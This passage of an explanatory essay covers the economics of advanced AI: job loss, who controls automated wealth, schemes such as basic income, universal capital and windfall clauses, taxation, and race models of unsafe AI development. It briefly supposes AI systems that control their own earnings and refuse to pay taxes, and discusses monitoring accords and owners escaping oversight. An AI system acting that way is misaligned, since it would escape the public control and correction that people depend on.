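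These differences affect the remedy. Breaking up a monopoly would help in Carvalho's scenario, and he considers competition policy a critical tool. It would help much less with Laine and Drago's problem, because five fully automated companies have no more need for workers than one does. It might even speed up the process that Kulveit and co-authors describe, since managers with more rivals face more pressure to hand decisions to machines.

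### What players feared in RAND's games

Experienced officials and executives share many of these worries when asked to imagine the situation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) draws on 26 tabletop games that the organisation ran between April 2025 and May 2026. A typical game lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had worked in government, leaders of businesses and civil-society groups, AI policy specialists and think-tank staff. The researchers described a plausible crisis caused by AGI and asked the players to reason through a response.

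In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment offices could respond. They expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending surged. They repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight, capture the political process and become as powerful as governments. They found no good way to handle competition with China, because rapid adoption of AI might destabilise the United States, while slow adoption might make it lose economic and geopolitical ground.

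The games are evidence of what practitioners fear, but they provide very little evidence of how likely it is. RAND's designers chose the crisis, so the players could not conclude that it would never happen. Agreement among a few hundred people who discussed similar scenarios is also weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. RAND used an AI tool to combine the notes, which staff then checked.

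The players know from experience how long it takes to change a tax code or enrol people in a new benefit, so their doubts about existing tools deserve more weight than their predictions about AI companies. RAND's recommendations concentrate on those tools. They include monitoring the labour market in real time, authorising emergency spending in advance to start when job losses cross a threshold, and enabling governments to test advanced AI systems themselves.

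### Would people really lose their rights?

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour employers do not value much, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. This arrangement can sustain itself. If one rich citizen evades taxes, the others fund the courts that force him to pay, and each keeps paying because the courts would punish anyone who stopped.

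Existing welfare states are an imperfect guide to a fully automated economy, though. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and most disabled people have relatives who work and vote. The owners of automated factories would not expect to become dependants. Trammell and Ho themselves warn that a shock, or a new agreement among the wealthy, could end the arrangement. The reply refutes the claim that people without economic value inevitably lose everything, but not the weaker claim that their rights can erode.

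States can also tax, regulate or seize companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists some of these powers in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). The government of a company's home country can forbid a product or shut down the development of more advanced models. Other governments can close their markets to the company and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Even a company with the best AI still needs land, electricity and chips, and for now governments decide who gets access to much of that.

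Officials who collect most of their revenue from three AI companies have a strong reason to please those companies, just as they now have reason to please taxpayers. Seizing the companies would increase the officials' power, but not necessarily the voters'. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after Franklin Roosevelt died.

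Rival owners might check one another, as the barons checked King John of England when they forced him to accept Magna Carta in 1215. Most of the English population was unfree and gained little from it. Rivalry has sometimes helped ordinary people much more. In 1867 the British Conservatives, competing with the Liberals, roughly doubled the electorate. Rivalry helped more in 1867 because the parties needed votes to hold power. Competition between owners would protect everyone else if elections still decided something the owners wanted.

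Owners may not stay evenly matched either. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* finds it implausible that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous, leaving a few owners about level with each other. The same reader objects to comparing Norway with the Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what good institutions can do. Norway was a democracy decades before it found oil, which suggests that institutions hold up better when they come before the windfall. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. No rich democracy has ever existed in which nobody's work was needed, so there is no direct evidence on whether democratic institutions would survive that.

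The political scientist Andy Hall, quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *ACHIEVING ABEL* (2026), expects voters to be furious about being shut out of a booming economy and thinks they might prevent the boom. Hall also argues that the people affected usually extract social contracts from the powerful, so he doubts the generous plans that AI companies are now offering. If he is right, people have the most leverage while companies still need workers, permits and public goodwill. Any rights they win during that time would have to last after that leverage is gone.

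### Comfortable and powerless

People can have high incomes and no political power. Suppose two countries each have one million people and an economy in which machines alone produce $100 billion a year. In the first, one family owns everything and gives every citizen $80,000 a year. In the second, the richest tenth receive 70 percent of all income, everyone else gets about $33,000 a year, and an elected parliament sets the taxes.

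The first country looks better in the statistics. Its Gini coefficient for income is 0.20, lower than in almost any real country, while the second country's is 0.60. Nine out of ten people also have more than twice as much money in the first country.

If the family then halves the payment, the Gini coefficient in the first country rises to 0.60 as well, and the citizens can do nothing about it. In the second country, a majority could vote to tax the richest tenth at 50 percent and share the money equally, which would raise everyone else's income to about $68,000. Measures of inequality reflect what the owners have done so far, so they don't show what the owners could do later.

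The risk that the family stops paying matters even to someone who cares only about money. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $80,000 a year forever is worth about $2.7 million today. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the family stops paying for good, that value falls to about $1.6 million, and the chance that the payments last fifty years is 36 percent.

Qatar is a partial example. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites many Qatari citizens as a group that has not needed to work for economic security. The emir governs with very few formal limits. Qataris elected most of an advisory council for the first time in 2021 and voted in a 2024 referendum to end those elections, but their generous benefits continued.

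Qatar's example supports Trammell and Ho in one respect, because a ruling family has supported its citizens for decades without needing much of their labour. It also supports the pessimists, because the benefits have not brought citizens much political power. However, citizens are a small minority of Qatar's residents, and migrants do most of the work. A ruler can afford to be generous to a small group whose loyalty is useful, so Qatar is weak evidence of how a few owners would treat eight billion people.

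### From a cheque to a switch

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control each gives citizens over the machines, as opposed to income from them.

| Scheme | What citizens get | What they can do if the owners become hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment from the government | Vote for politicians who will tax or regulate the owners |
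| Sovereign wealth fund | Income or services from shares that the state owns | Elect a government that uses its votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Vote the shares and collect dividends without going through the state |
| Universal capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that controls some of the equipment | Redirect the equipment, shut it down or destroy it |

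A shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves, while a basic income depends on what the government can still tax. The order of the schemes is only approximate, because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more influence than millions of scattered shareholders would have. If 340 million Americans split a tenth of a company equally, each would have one vote in 3.4 billion. Even a large block of ordinary shares may give its holders little influence when founders hold special shares with most of the votes.

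Kill switches are meant to replace the strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that a badly built system for destroying vital infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it to show how direct citizens' control over machines could become. That control would also need constant renewal. If the number of machines doubled every year while citizens controlled a fixed number, their share would fall from a tenth to about one ten-thousandth in ten years.

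The government could instead give people cash and let them buy shares if they want the security. Trammell and Ho see three reasons it might not. People used to living on wages may save too little. Large investors get better deals than small ones. And if concentrated ownership threatens democracy, each citizen who holds some capital also protects the others, a benefit nobody considers when deciding how much to save.

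Russia tested something like universal capital in 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and by the end of the decade a small group owned much of Russian industry, partly through later deals with the government. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that citizens should not be able to sell their universal capital or accumulate other people's.

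A high tax on capital that pays for a basic income could give people the same income as universal capital, but it would leave the original owners in control of the machines, with an incentive to hide profits, move abroad or lobby for smaller payments. The payment would also need a rule for raising it as the economy grows. If output per person starts at $100,000 and grows by 20 percent a year, a fixed payment of $20,000 falls from a fifth of output to about 3 percent within ten years. A fixed percentage of all shares would grow in value automatically with the economy.

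Either scheme works better if countries cooperate, because capital can move between them. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal that would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales within the country, so that a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

### Promises from the companies

In a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Suppose a company promises a fifth of its profit above a threshold of 1 percent of world output, which is currently about $1.28 trillion a year. If it made $5 trillion in a year, it would owe $744 billion, or about $90 for every person on Earth. In Peterson's reference case, $330 billion of yearly cash would justify OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation. OpenAI would owe nothing on that amount, which is enormous for one company but still below the threshold.

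Such a promise appeals mainly because companies give up little by making it while the profits seem remote. But the clause gives the public no control over the company, and a firm powerful enough to earn those profits might also be powerful enough to break its promise. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* criticises both the clause and basic income for relying entirely on redistribution.

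OpenAI adopted a related idea in 2019, when it capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit that controlled the company would get anything above that. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and investors now own ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

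The trade leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse off if it becomes extremely valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI ended up worth $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap, while its 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI became worth $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake, before any extra shares. The two arrangements give the foundation the same amount if OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. The old cap was therefore much better suited to the extreme concentration that people worry about.

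Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In his most detailed example, foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, can invest in a single American company, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The American government keeps its power to regulate the company but promises not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. Some of the data centres are abroad, which makes the promise harder to break. Bostrom hopes that powerful people who own shares will defend property rights, and that rival countries will prefer buying a stake to racing to develop AGI.

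Bostrom argues that this would distribute the gains more equally than a national project would. If the United States took over AGI and every American had an equal stake, 95.8 percent of the world's population would have none, and the global Gini coefficient for the gains would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, and taxes on profits would spread the gains further. Even 0.90 is extremely unequal, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

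Bostrom's example also separates income from control. It has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the founders might hold the most powerful class. If that class made up 1 percent of all shares and the 10-vote class 9 percent, the top 1 percent of shares would carry about 85 percent of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that ideally many people would hold votes as well as shares. The promises against expropriation protect investors from a corrupt government, but they also weaken a democratic government that wants to reclaim power from the company.

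### Taxes after wages

All the public schemes need money, and modern governments get much of theirs by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a tax on wages could raise as the labour share falls. A higher rate brings in more from each dollar of pay but also makes people work less. With s for the labour share and ε for how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay, the largest possible revenue is

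revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

The table assumes that ε is 0.5, so a 10 percent rise in take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent more.

| Labour share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 83 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 95 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 99.5 percent | 1 percent |

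American governments collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes. Once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, a tax on wages alone could not raise that much. Korinek and Lockwood add that output would probably be much larger by then, so the revenue in dollars might still rise. A government that only wanted to maintain its present services could do so for longer than the table implies.

Their preferred replacement is a tax on consumption, such as a sales tax or value-added tax. A 25 percent tax on spending turns $1,000 into $800 of goods, just as a 20 percent income tax would. Unlike a wage tax, it also reaches people who live on existing wealth. If the rate never changes, people gain nothing by changing when they spend, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. A yearly tax on the ordinary return to capital does, so fewer machines get built. To replace all existing American taxes, a consumption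 tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent.

Very high tax rates would encourage people to evade the tax or make more things at home. When those problems limit the rate, Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on capital becomes useful. They also favour taxing land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits, because the land would still be there and the monopoly would still operate despite the tax.

The effect of taxing AI itself depends on who is buying. If a family pays for an AI tutor, a tax on tokens (the small units of text in which providers measure use) is a tax on consumption. If a bakery pays for AI to plan its deliveries, the same tax makes the bakery less efficient. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose charging the tax at the point of sale and argue that this could offset the loss of other tax revenue. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to help in the short run but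 to become irrelevant once most income goes to chips and robots instead of software.

Consumption taxes raise little if the owners of AI hardly consume anything. A few extremely rich people, or AI systems that control their own earnings, might reinvest nearly all their income in more machines. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such an economy to harvesting a forest that keeps growing. In their simplest model, the best tax takes a share of the capital each year equal to the annual rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

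Suppose the capital is worth $100 trillion and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. A 4 percent harvest yields $4.8 trillion in the first year, and the capital still grows by 15 percent. A 10 percent harvest yields $12 trillion, but the capital grows by only 8 percent. The 10 percent rate raises more each year for the first 15 years and less after that. In year 50, the 4 percent rate raises about nine times as much. Under a different and arguably more realistic assumption about how people value future gains, the best rate in the model is about 11 percent.

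The calculation assumes that a government can still collect the tax. If a few owners or AI systems controlled nearly the whole economy, they might refuse to pay, and citizens could no longer use strikes or wages to pressure them. So a tax can solve the revenue problem only if the government remains independent of the owners. That is one reason to acquire shares or change the tax system early, while the labour share is still high.

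### If the value proves small

A good policy also has to make sense if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The table shows what some of the schemes would pay each American per year in two extreme cases. In the first, AI adds only Acemoglu's 0.7 percent to output. In the second, output rises tenfold and all of it goes to the owners of capital.

| Scheme | AI adds 0.7 percent | Output rises tenfold |
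|---|---|---|
| Basic income fixed at $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Basic income equal to 10 percent of output | $9,700 | $96,000 |
| Public fund or personal accounts holding a tenth of all American capital | $3,200 | $96,000 |

The fixed basic income is the most expensive choice if AI disappoints. It would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, raising total American taxes by about two-fifths while most people still had their wages. The shares would pay less, and nearly half of the $3,200 would have to go toward replacing old equipment. Buying a tenth of American capital would cost the government around $10 trillion at today's ratio of capital to output. But the shares would keep most of that value if AI disappointed and pay much more if it succeeded. Korinek and Lockwood recommend shares partly as insurance, since they would pay best just when wages and the taxes on them were collapsing.

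A stake in the AI developers alone would be a much smaller prize. A tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic was worth about $330 billion in early December 2026. At a return of 5 percent, it would pay each American $49 a year. Other schemes would pay even less in the modest case:

- A windfall clause would pay nothing.
- A 20 percent token tax on what consumers worldwide spent on the main AI tools in 2025 would have raised $2.8 billion, or about 34 cents per person.
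- Investors in Bostrom's global company would own shares in a disappointing business, and people without shares would lose nothing.
- Kill switches would be an expensive safeguard against a danger that never came.

Consumption taxes would hardly be affected, because people would still be spending money on ordinary things.

Google DeepMind researchers have evaluated policies across this range in two papers, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies on whether they give people agency and democratic power, protect welfare, and hold up in different scenarios, and whether governments could carry them out. The other paper used a team of AI agents to assess 24 policies for scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, which pays people who earn little and phases out as they earn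 more.

A negative income tax that guaranteed $15,000 and took back 50 cents of every dollar earned would pay $5,000 to someone who earned $20,000, and nothing to anyone who earned $30,000 or more. It would cost little if few people lost their jobs. If everyone did, its cost would rise to $5.1 trillion a year without any new law. This makes it a sensible policy for an uncertain future, but on Trammell and Ho's scale it gives citizens no more control than a basic income does. Anthropic has similarly sorted policy ideas by how large AI's effects turn out to be, including some for modest changes.

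Governments have adopted very little of this so far. No country had introduced a permanent universal basic income by September 2026, according to Growiec and colleagues. Brookings describes emerging policies in American states, such as a right to retraining and rules that keep a human involved in automated work. These policies help people who are changing jobs but give them no ownership. The best-known public funds that share a windfall get their money from oil. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, and Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services.

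OpenAI has proposed an American public wealth fund. The blogger Nicolle Weeks, who dates the proposal to April 2026, argues that ordinary taxation would serve the same purpose without leaving the owners in charge of the machinery. Futurism objected that the fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. That danger would be smaller if the fund held shares in the whole economy, as OpenAI's proposal partly suggests.

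The closest thing to universal capital in American law is a provision of a 2025 tax law, unrelated to AI, that puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, a child will have about $2,400 at 18. If AI made the shares worth ten times as much, the child would have about $24,000, or roughly a quarter of current annual GDP per person. The accounts hold index funds, and the fund managers cast the votes that come with the shares.

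## What the size of the prize means for safety

Schemes for sharing the gains from AI assume that the technology arrives without a disaster. Stuart Russell thinks the size of the gains makes a disaster more likely. He values human-level AI at $15 quadrillion, and in December 2025 he called this a "quadrillion dollar magnet" that leads companies to put speed before safety (Shortform, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, 2025). Two months later, at a summit in New Delhi, he accused governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. According to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm". He said that anyone who did so alone would lose the lead to competitors and then be thrown out by investors. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*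 (Mills, 2026) also doubted that the race could be reconciled with safety.

Russell gives two explanations here. In the first, the value of AI is a magnet that pulls harder the bigger it is, so the problem is the total value. In the second, a chief executive fears being overtaken, so the problem is the gap between winning and losing, which can be small even when the total is enormous.

### A race between two teams

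*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

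A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival succeeding. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows its own ability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 because it succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the team gains 0.8 points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one point more likely, which costs it 0.5 points. The cut pays. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at 0.5. With n teams, they all settle at

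safety level = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent, although both teams would be better off if neither had cut anything. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they give these results:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
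| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Two teams, ability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |

The zeros come from an assumption that full precautions remove all danger, which nobody can promise for real AI.

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a team that knows a rival is close behind could lose its lead by being careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this. A player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely the player developed. These findings were exploratory and had not been preregistered. The race was also short, and only the player who took a risk could be harmed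 by it, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people too.

Companies that had agreed to slow down would need information about one another to check that the agreement was being kept. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The teams in the 2013 model have no such agreement, so knowing more about each other only intensifies their rivalry. That result therefore does not mean that AI companies should keep more secrets.

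### The total or the gap

Multiplying every payoff in the two-team race by ten changes nothing, because the gain and the cost of cutting corners both grow tenfold. If a disaster is worth nothing to anyone, enmity is the gap between winning and losing as a share of the winner's payoff:

e = (value of winning − value of a rival's win) ÷ value of winning

Suppose each of two companies would gain $1 trillion by winning and $0.5 trillion if the other built a safe AI, perhaps because its ordinary business would benefit. Then e is 0.5 and both take full precautions. They would do the same if the sums were $10 trillion and $5 trillion. But if the winner's payoff rose to $10 trillion and the loser's stayed at $0.5 trillion, e would be 0.95, the safety level would drop to 0.53 and the chance of disaster would be 47 percent.

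A bigger prize is therefore dangerous in this model when the winner keeps the increase. Shared ownership could offset this danger. If each company owned a third of the other, even a race in which the winner took the whole $10 trillion would have an e of 0.5. Google, for example, develops its own models and owns part of Anthropic. Companies that own large parts of each other also have less reason to compete on price, so customers might pay for the extra safety through higher prices.

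The total could still matter by attracting more competitors. A $15 quadrillion prize draws companies and investors that would ignore a $15 billion one, and going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. That seems to me the strongest version of Russell's claim that the prize acts as a magnet.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about totals with a more detailed model of three companies. They divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. At full speed they get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are illustrative. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, measured as a monthly rate added up over time.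 The threshold is

(3 companies × 0.25) + (7.5 × 2 rivals × 0.5) = 8.25 percent

Here 0.25 percent is the monthly discount rate, 7.5 percent measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds against a rival, and 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the three companies stand to lose. Their absolute wealth doesn't enter the formula. If a single rule bound all three, the threshold for accepting a month of delay would be 0.25 percent, because no company would gain or lose ground on the others. They would then take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

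| Change to the three-company race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75 percent |
| The prize is a quarter of the total stake | 49 percent |
| The prize is three quarters of the total stake | 81 percent |
| Speed matters half as much to who wins | 49 percent |
| Two companies | 53 percent |
| Four or five companies | 81 percent |

The model can't prove that prizes cause racing, because Gan chose the 7.5 percent to make the companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Competition for the prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, it accounts on average for 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 percent in the main case. The rest of the gap arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others.

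### Would they stop if everyone else did?

The growth economist Charles Jones, whose work on weak links appeared earlier, told Gilson (2026) that the AI race is a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Each company also tells itself that it may be safer than its rivals and so ought to stay in the race.

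Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop, according to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would keep going even then, as the two teams above would if they both began with full precautions. If Amodei and Hassabis mean it, they lack trust that the others would stop, and inspections might provide enough of it. If they would be tempted to cheat, they would also need penalties.

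*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the dilemma, arguing that racing increases the dangers to the racer and makes rivals more likely to race, so slowing down can be in one's own interest even without an agreement. The argument depends on how strongly rivals respond. In Gan's simulation they respond only a little. When one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and a common rule would reduce it by about four times as much.

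### How much risk is the prize worth?

Even without a race, someone might argue that a technology worth quadrillions justifies some chance of catastrophe. Russell rejects the premise in Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, saying "Without safety you don't get the benefits," because everyone loses if an uncontrollable system is built, no matter who builds it first. That is true if the disaster happens, but a society that doesn't know whether it will happen still has to decide how large a chance to take.

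Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs AI's economic gains against the risk of extinction using the value people place on their own lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times a year's consumption. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance that everyone dies. Because a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. On these assumptions, running AI for another year is worthwhile until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

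How soon people would stop running the AI depends on the curvature of their utility function. With a curvature of 1, they would run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, becoming 57 percent richer and accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly danger were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent from the start, and they would never switch it on.

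Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction when people first adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk his imaginary society would accept in return for 10 percent yearly growth instead of 2 percent, or for unlimited consumption straight away.

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | The same, and lifespans double | Unlimited consumption | The same, and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
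| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 27 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

Jones finds the answers for a curvature of 1 unappealing, because unlimited wealth would then justify almost any gamble short of certain death. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner weigh the same trade-off in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Putting their assumptions, including a curvature of 1.5, into Jones's formula with his value of life gives an acceptable risk of about 15 percent. Raising the curvature to 2 halves that risk.

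### Why more money need not justify more risk

With a curvature of 2 and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is then 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold rise in consumption. If the economy would otherwise stand still, the largest risk worth taking for that rise is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13.0 percent. A hundredfold rise would be worth about $150 quadrillion on Russell's method, eleven times his original figure, but it would raise well-being only to 6.99 and the largest risk worth taking to 14.2 percent.

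Changing who gets the money has a much larger effect. If one person in every hundred received the whole gain from the tenfold rise, the other 99 would be risking their lives for no gain, and the acceptable risk, averaged over everybody, would fall from 13 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

People would also disagree about the gamble even if everyone's consumption rose tenfold. On the same scale, someone who consumes a quarter of the average would accept a 55 percent chance of death for that rise, and someone who consumes five times the average would accept less than 3 percent. The numbers are fragile, but Jones makes the general point that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich ones. That fits poorly with the usual picture of the AI race, in which very rich people take the risk on behalf of everyone else.

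Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than money can, because they offset the risk of death directly. Jones's optimistic case cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent at a curvature of 2. Lowering the discount rate, which gives future generations more weight, strengthens the effect. The acceptable risk for unlimited consumption then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises to 91 percent if they double, because every later generation would live longer too.

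That last figure is hard to accept as advice. Jones counts a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he notes that many people feel otherwise. His model also compares using AI now with never using it, and he says that waiting for safer AI might be better than either. On his figures, waiting ten years would keep ordinary mortality half a percentage point higher each year than if AI were used now, or about 5 points in total. If the chance of extinction were 20 percent today, the delay would save lives if it cut that chance below about 16 percent.

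Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that delay could be riskier if humanity is in a dangerous period that faster growth would shorten by making people rich enough to pay for protection. But Acemoglu and Lensman show that waiting can be best when any damage from a new technology would be irreversible. The main question is whether safety improves mostly with time or with wealth.

### Paying to reduce the risk

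If AI is coming anyway, the question becomes how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American government agencies typically use as the value of a statistical life. They infer such values from how much people will pay to make small risks smaller. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is then worth

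1 percent × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, it comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, though Jones doubts that 4 percent was the right amount.

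The amount worth spending on safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which may not be much. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For the United States, that would be about $5 trillion a year, nearly seven times what the five big technology companies expect to invest in 2026.

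Jones then drew the uncertain numbers at random 10 million times. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the danger was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, in about two-thirds of cases. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the danger was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, the best amount would be zero. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give the right figure but that it was far higher than current spending.

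These sums count only people who are alive now. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the main case from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. A more valuable AI also raises the best amount to spend, because people would have better lives to lose. If a life were worth $15 million after AI, the main case would rise to 20.2 percent. So a larger prize is a reason to spend more on safety, regardless of how it affects the risk people would accept.

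The estimate depends on a guess about what money can achieve, which nobody has measured. Spending even 1 percent of GDP would require far more trained safety researchers than exist today. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for the research.

### A few developers or many

In most of these models, the risk is lower with fewer developers. Adding competitors increases the danger in nearly every version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model. An exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

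Small groups can also reach agreements more easily. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of its board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

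The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies race as before. Stronger audits would help somewhat if they led companies to do more safety research. In the model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies respond by speeding up. A binding limit on research would do far more, but competitors who meet to agree on limits may also agree on prices. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

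Government can also act quickly when there is only one company to deal with. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because tests had shown alarming hacking abilities. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Whether or not the order was prudent, it took only one instruction to enforce. That speed would be a weakness if many hospitals or power grids depended on the model being switched off.

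The case for having few developers depends on the kind of failure people fear. Suppose every developer has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious failure, independent of the others. With one developer, the yearly chance of at least one failure is 2 percent. With five, it is almost 10 percent. If any failure could kill everyone, one developer is much safer. If a failure means an outage, a hidden flaw or an owner who abuses control, five are safer, because each failure affects only a fifth of users, who can turn to the other four developers.

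Openness raises the same difficulty. If all developers published their findings at once, none could get ahead, and Gan's companies would slow to the coordinated pace. But Jones worries about what would happen if everyone had access to the technology. "If eight billion people had access to the red button," he asked Gilson, could anyone be sure that nobody would push it?

### Who gets to look inside

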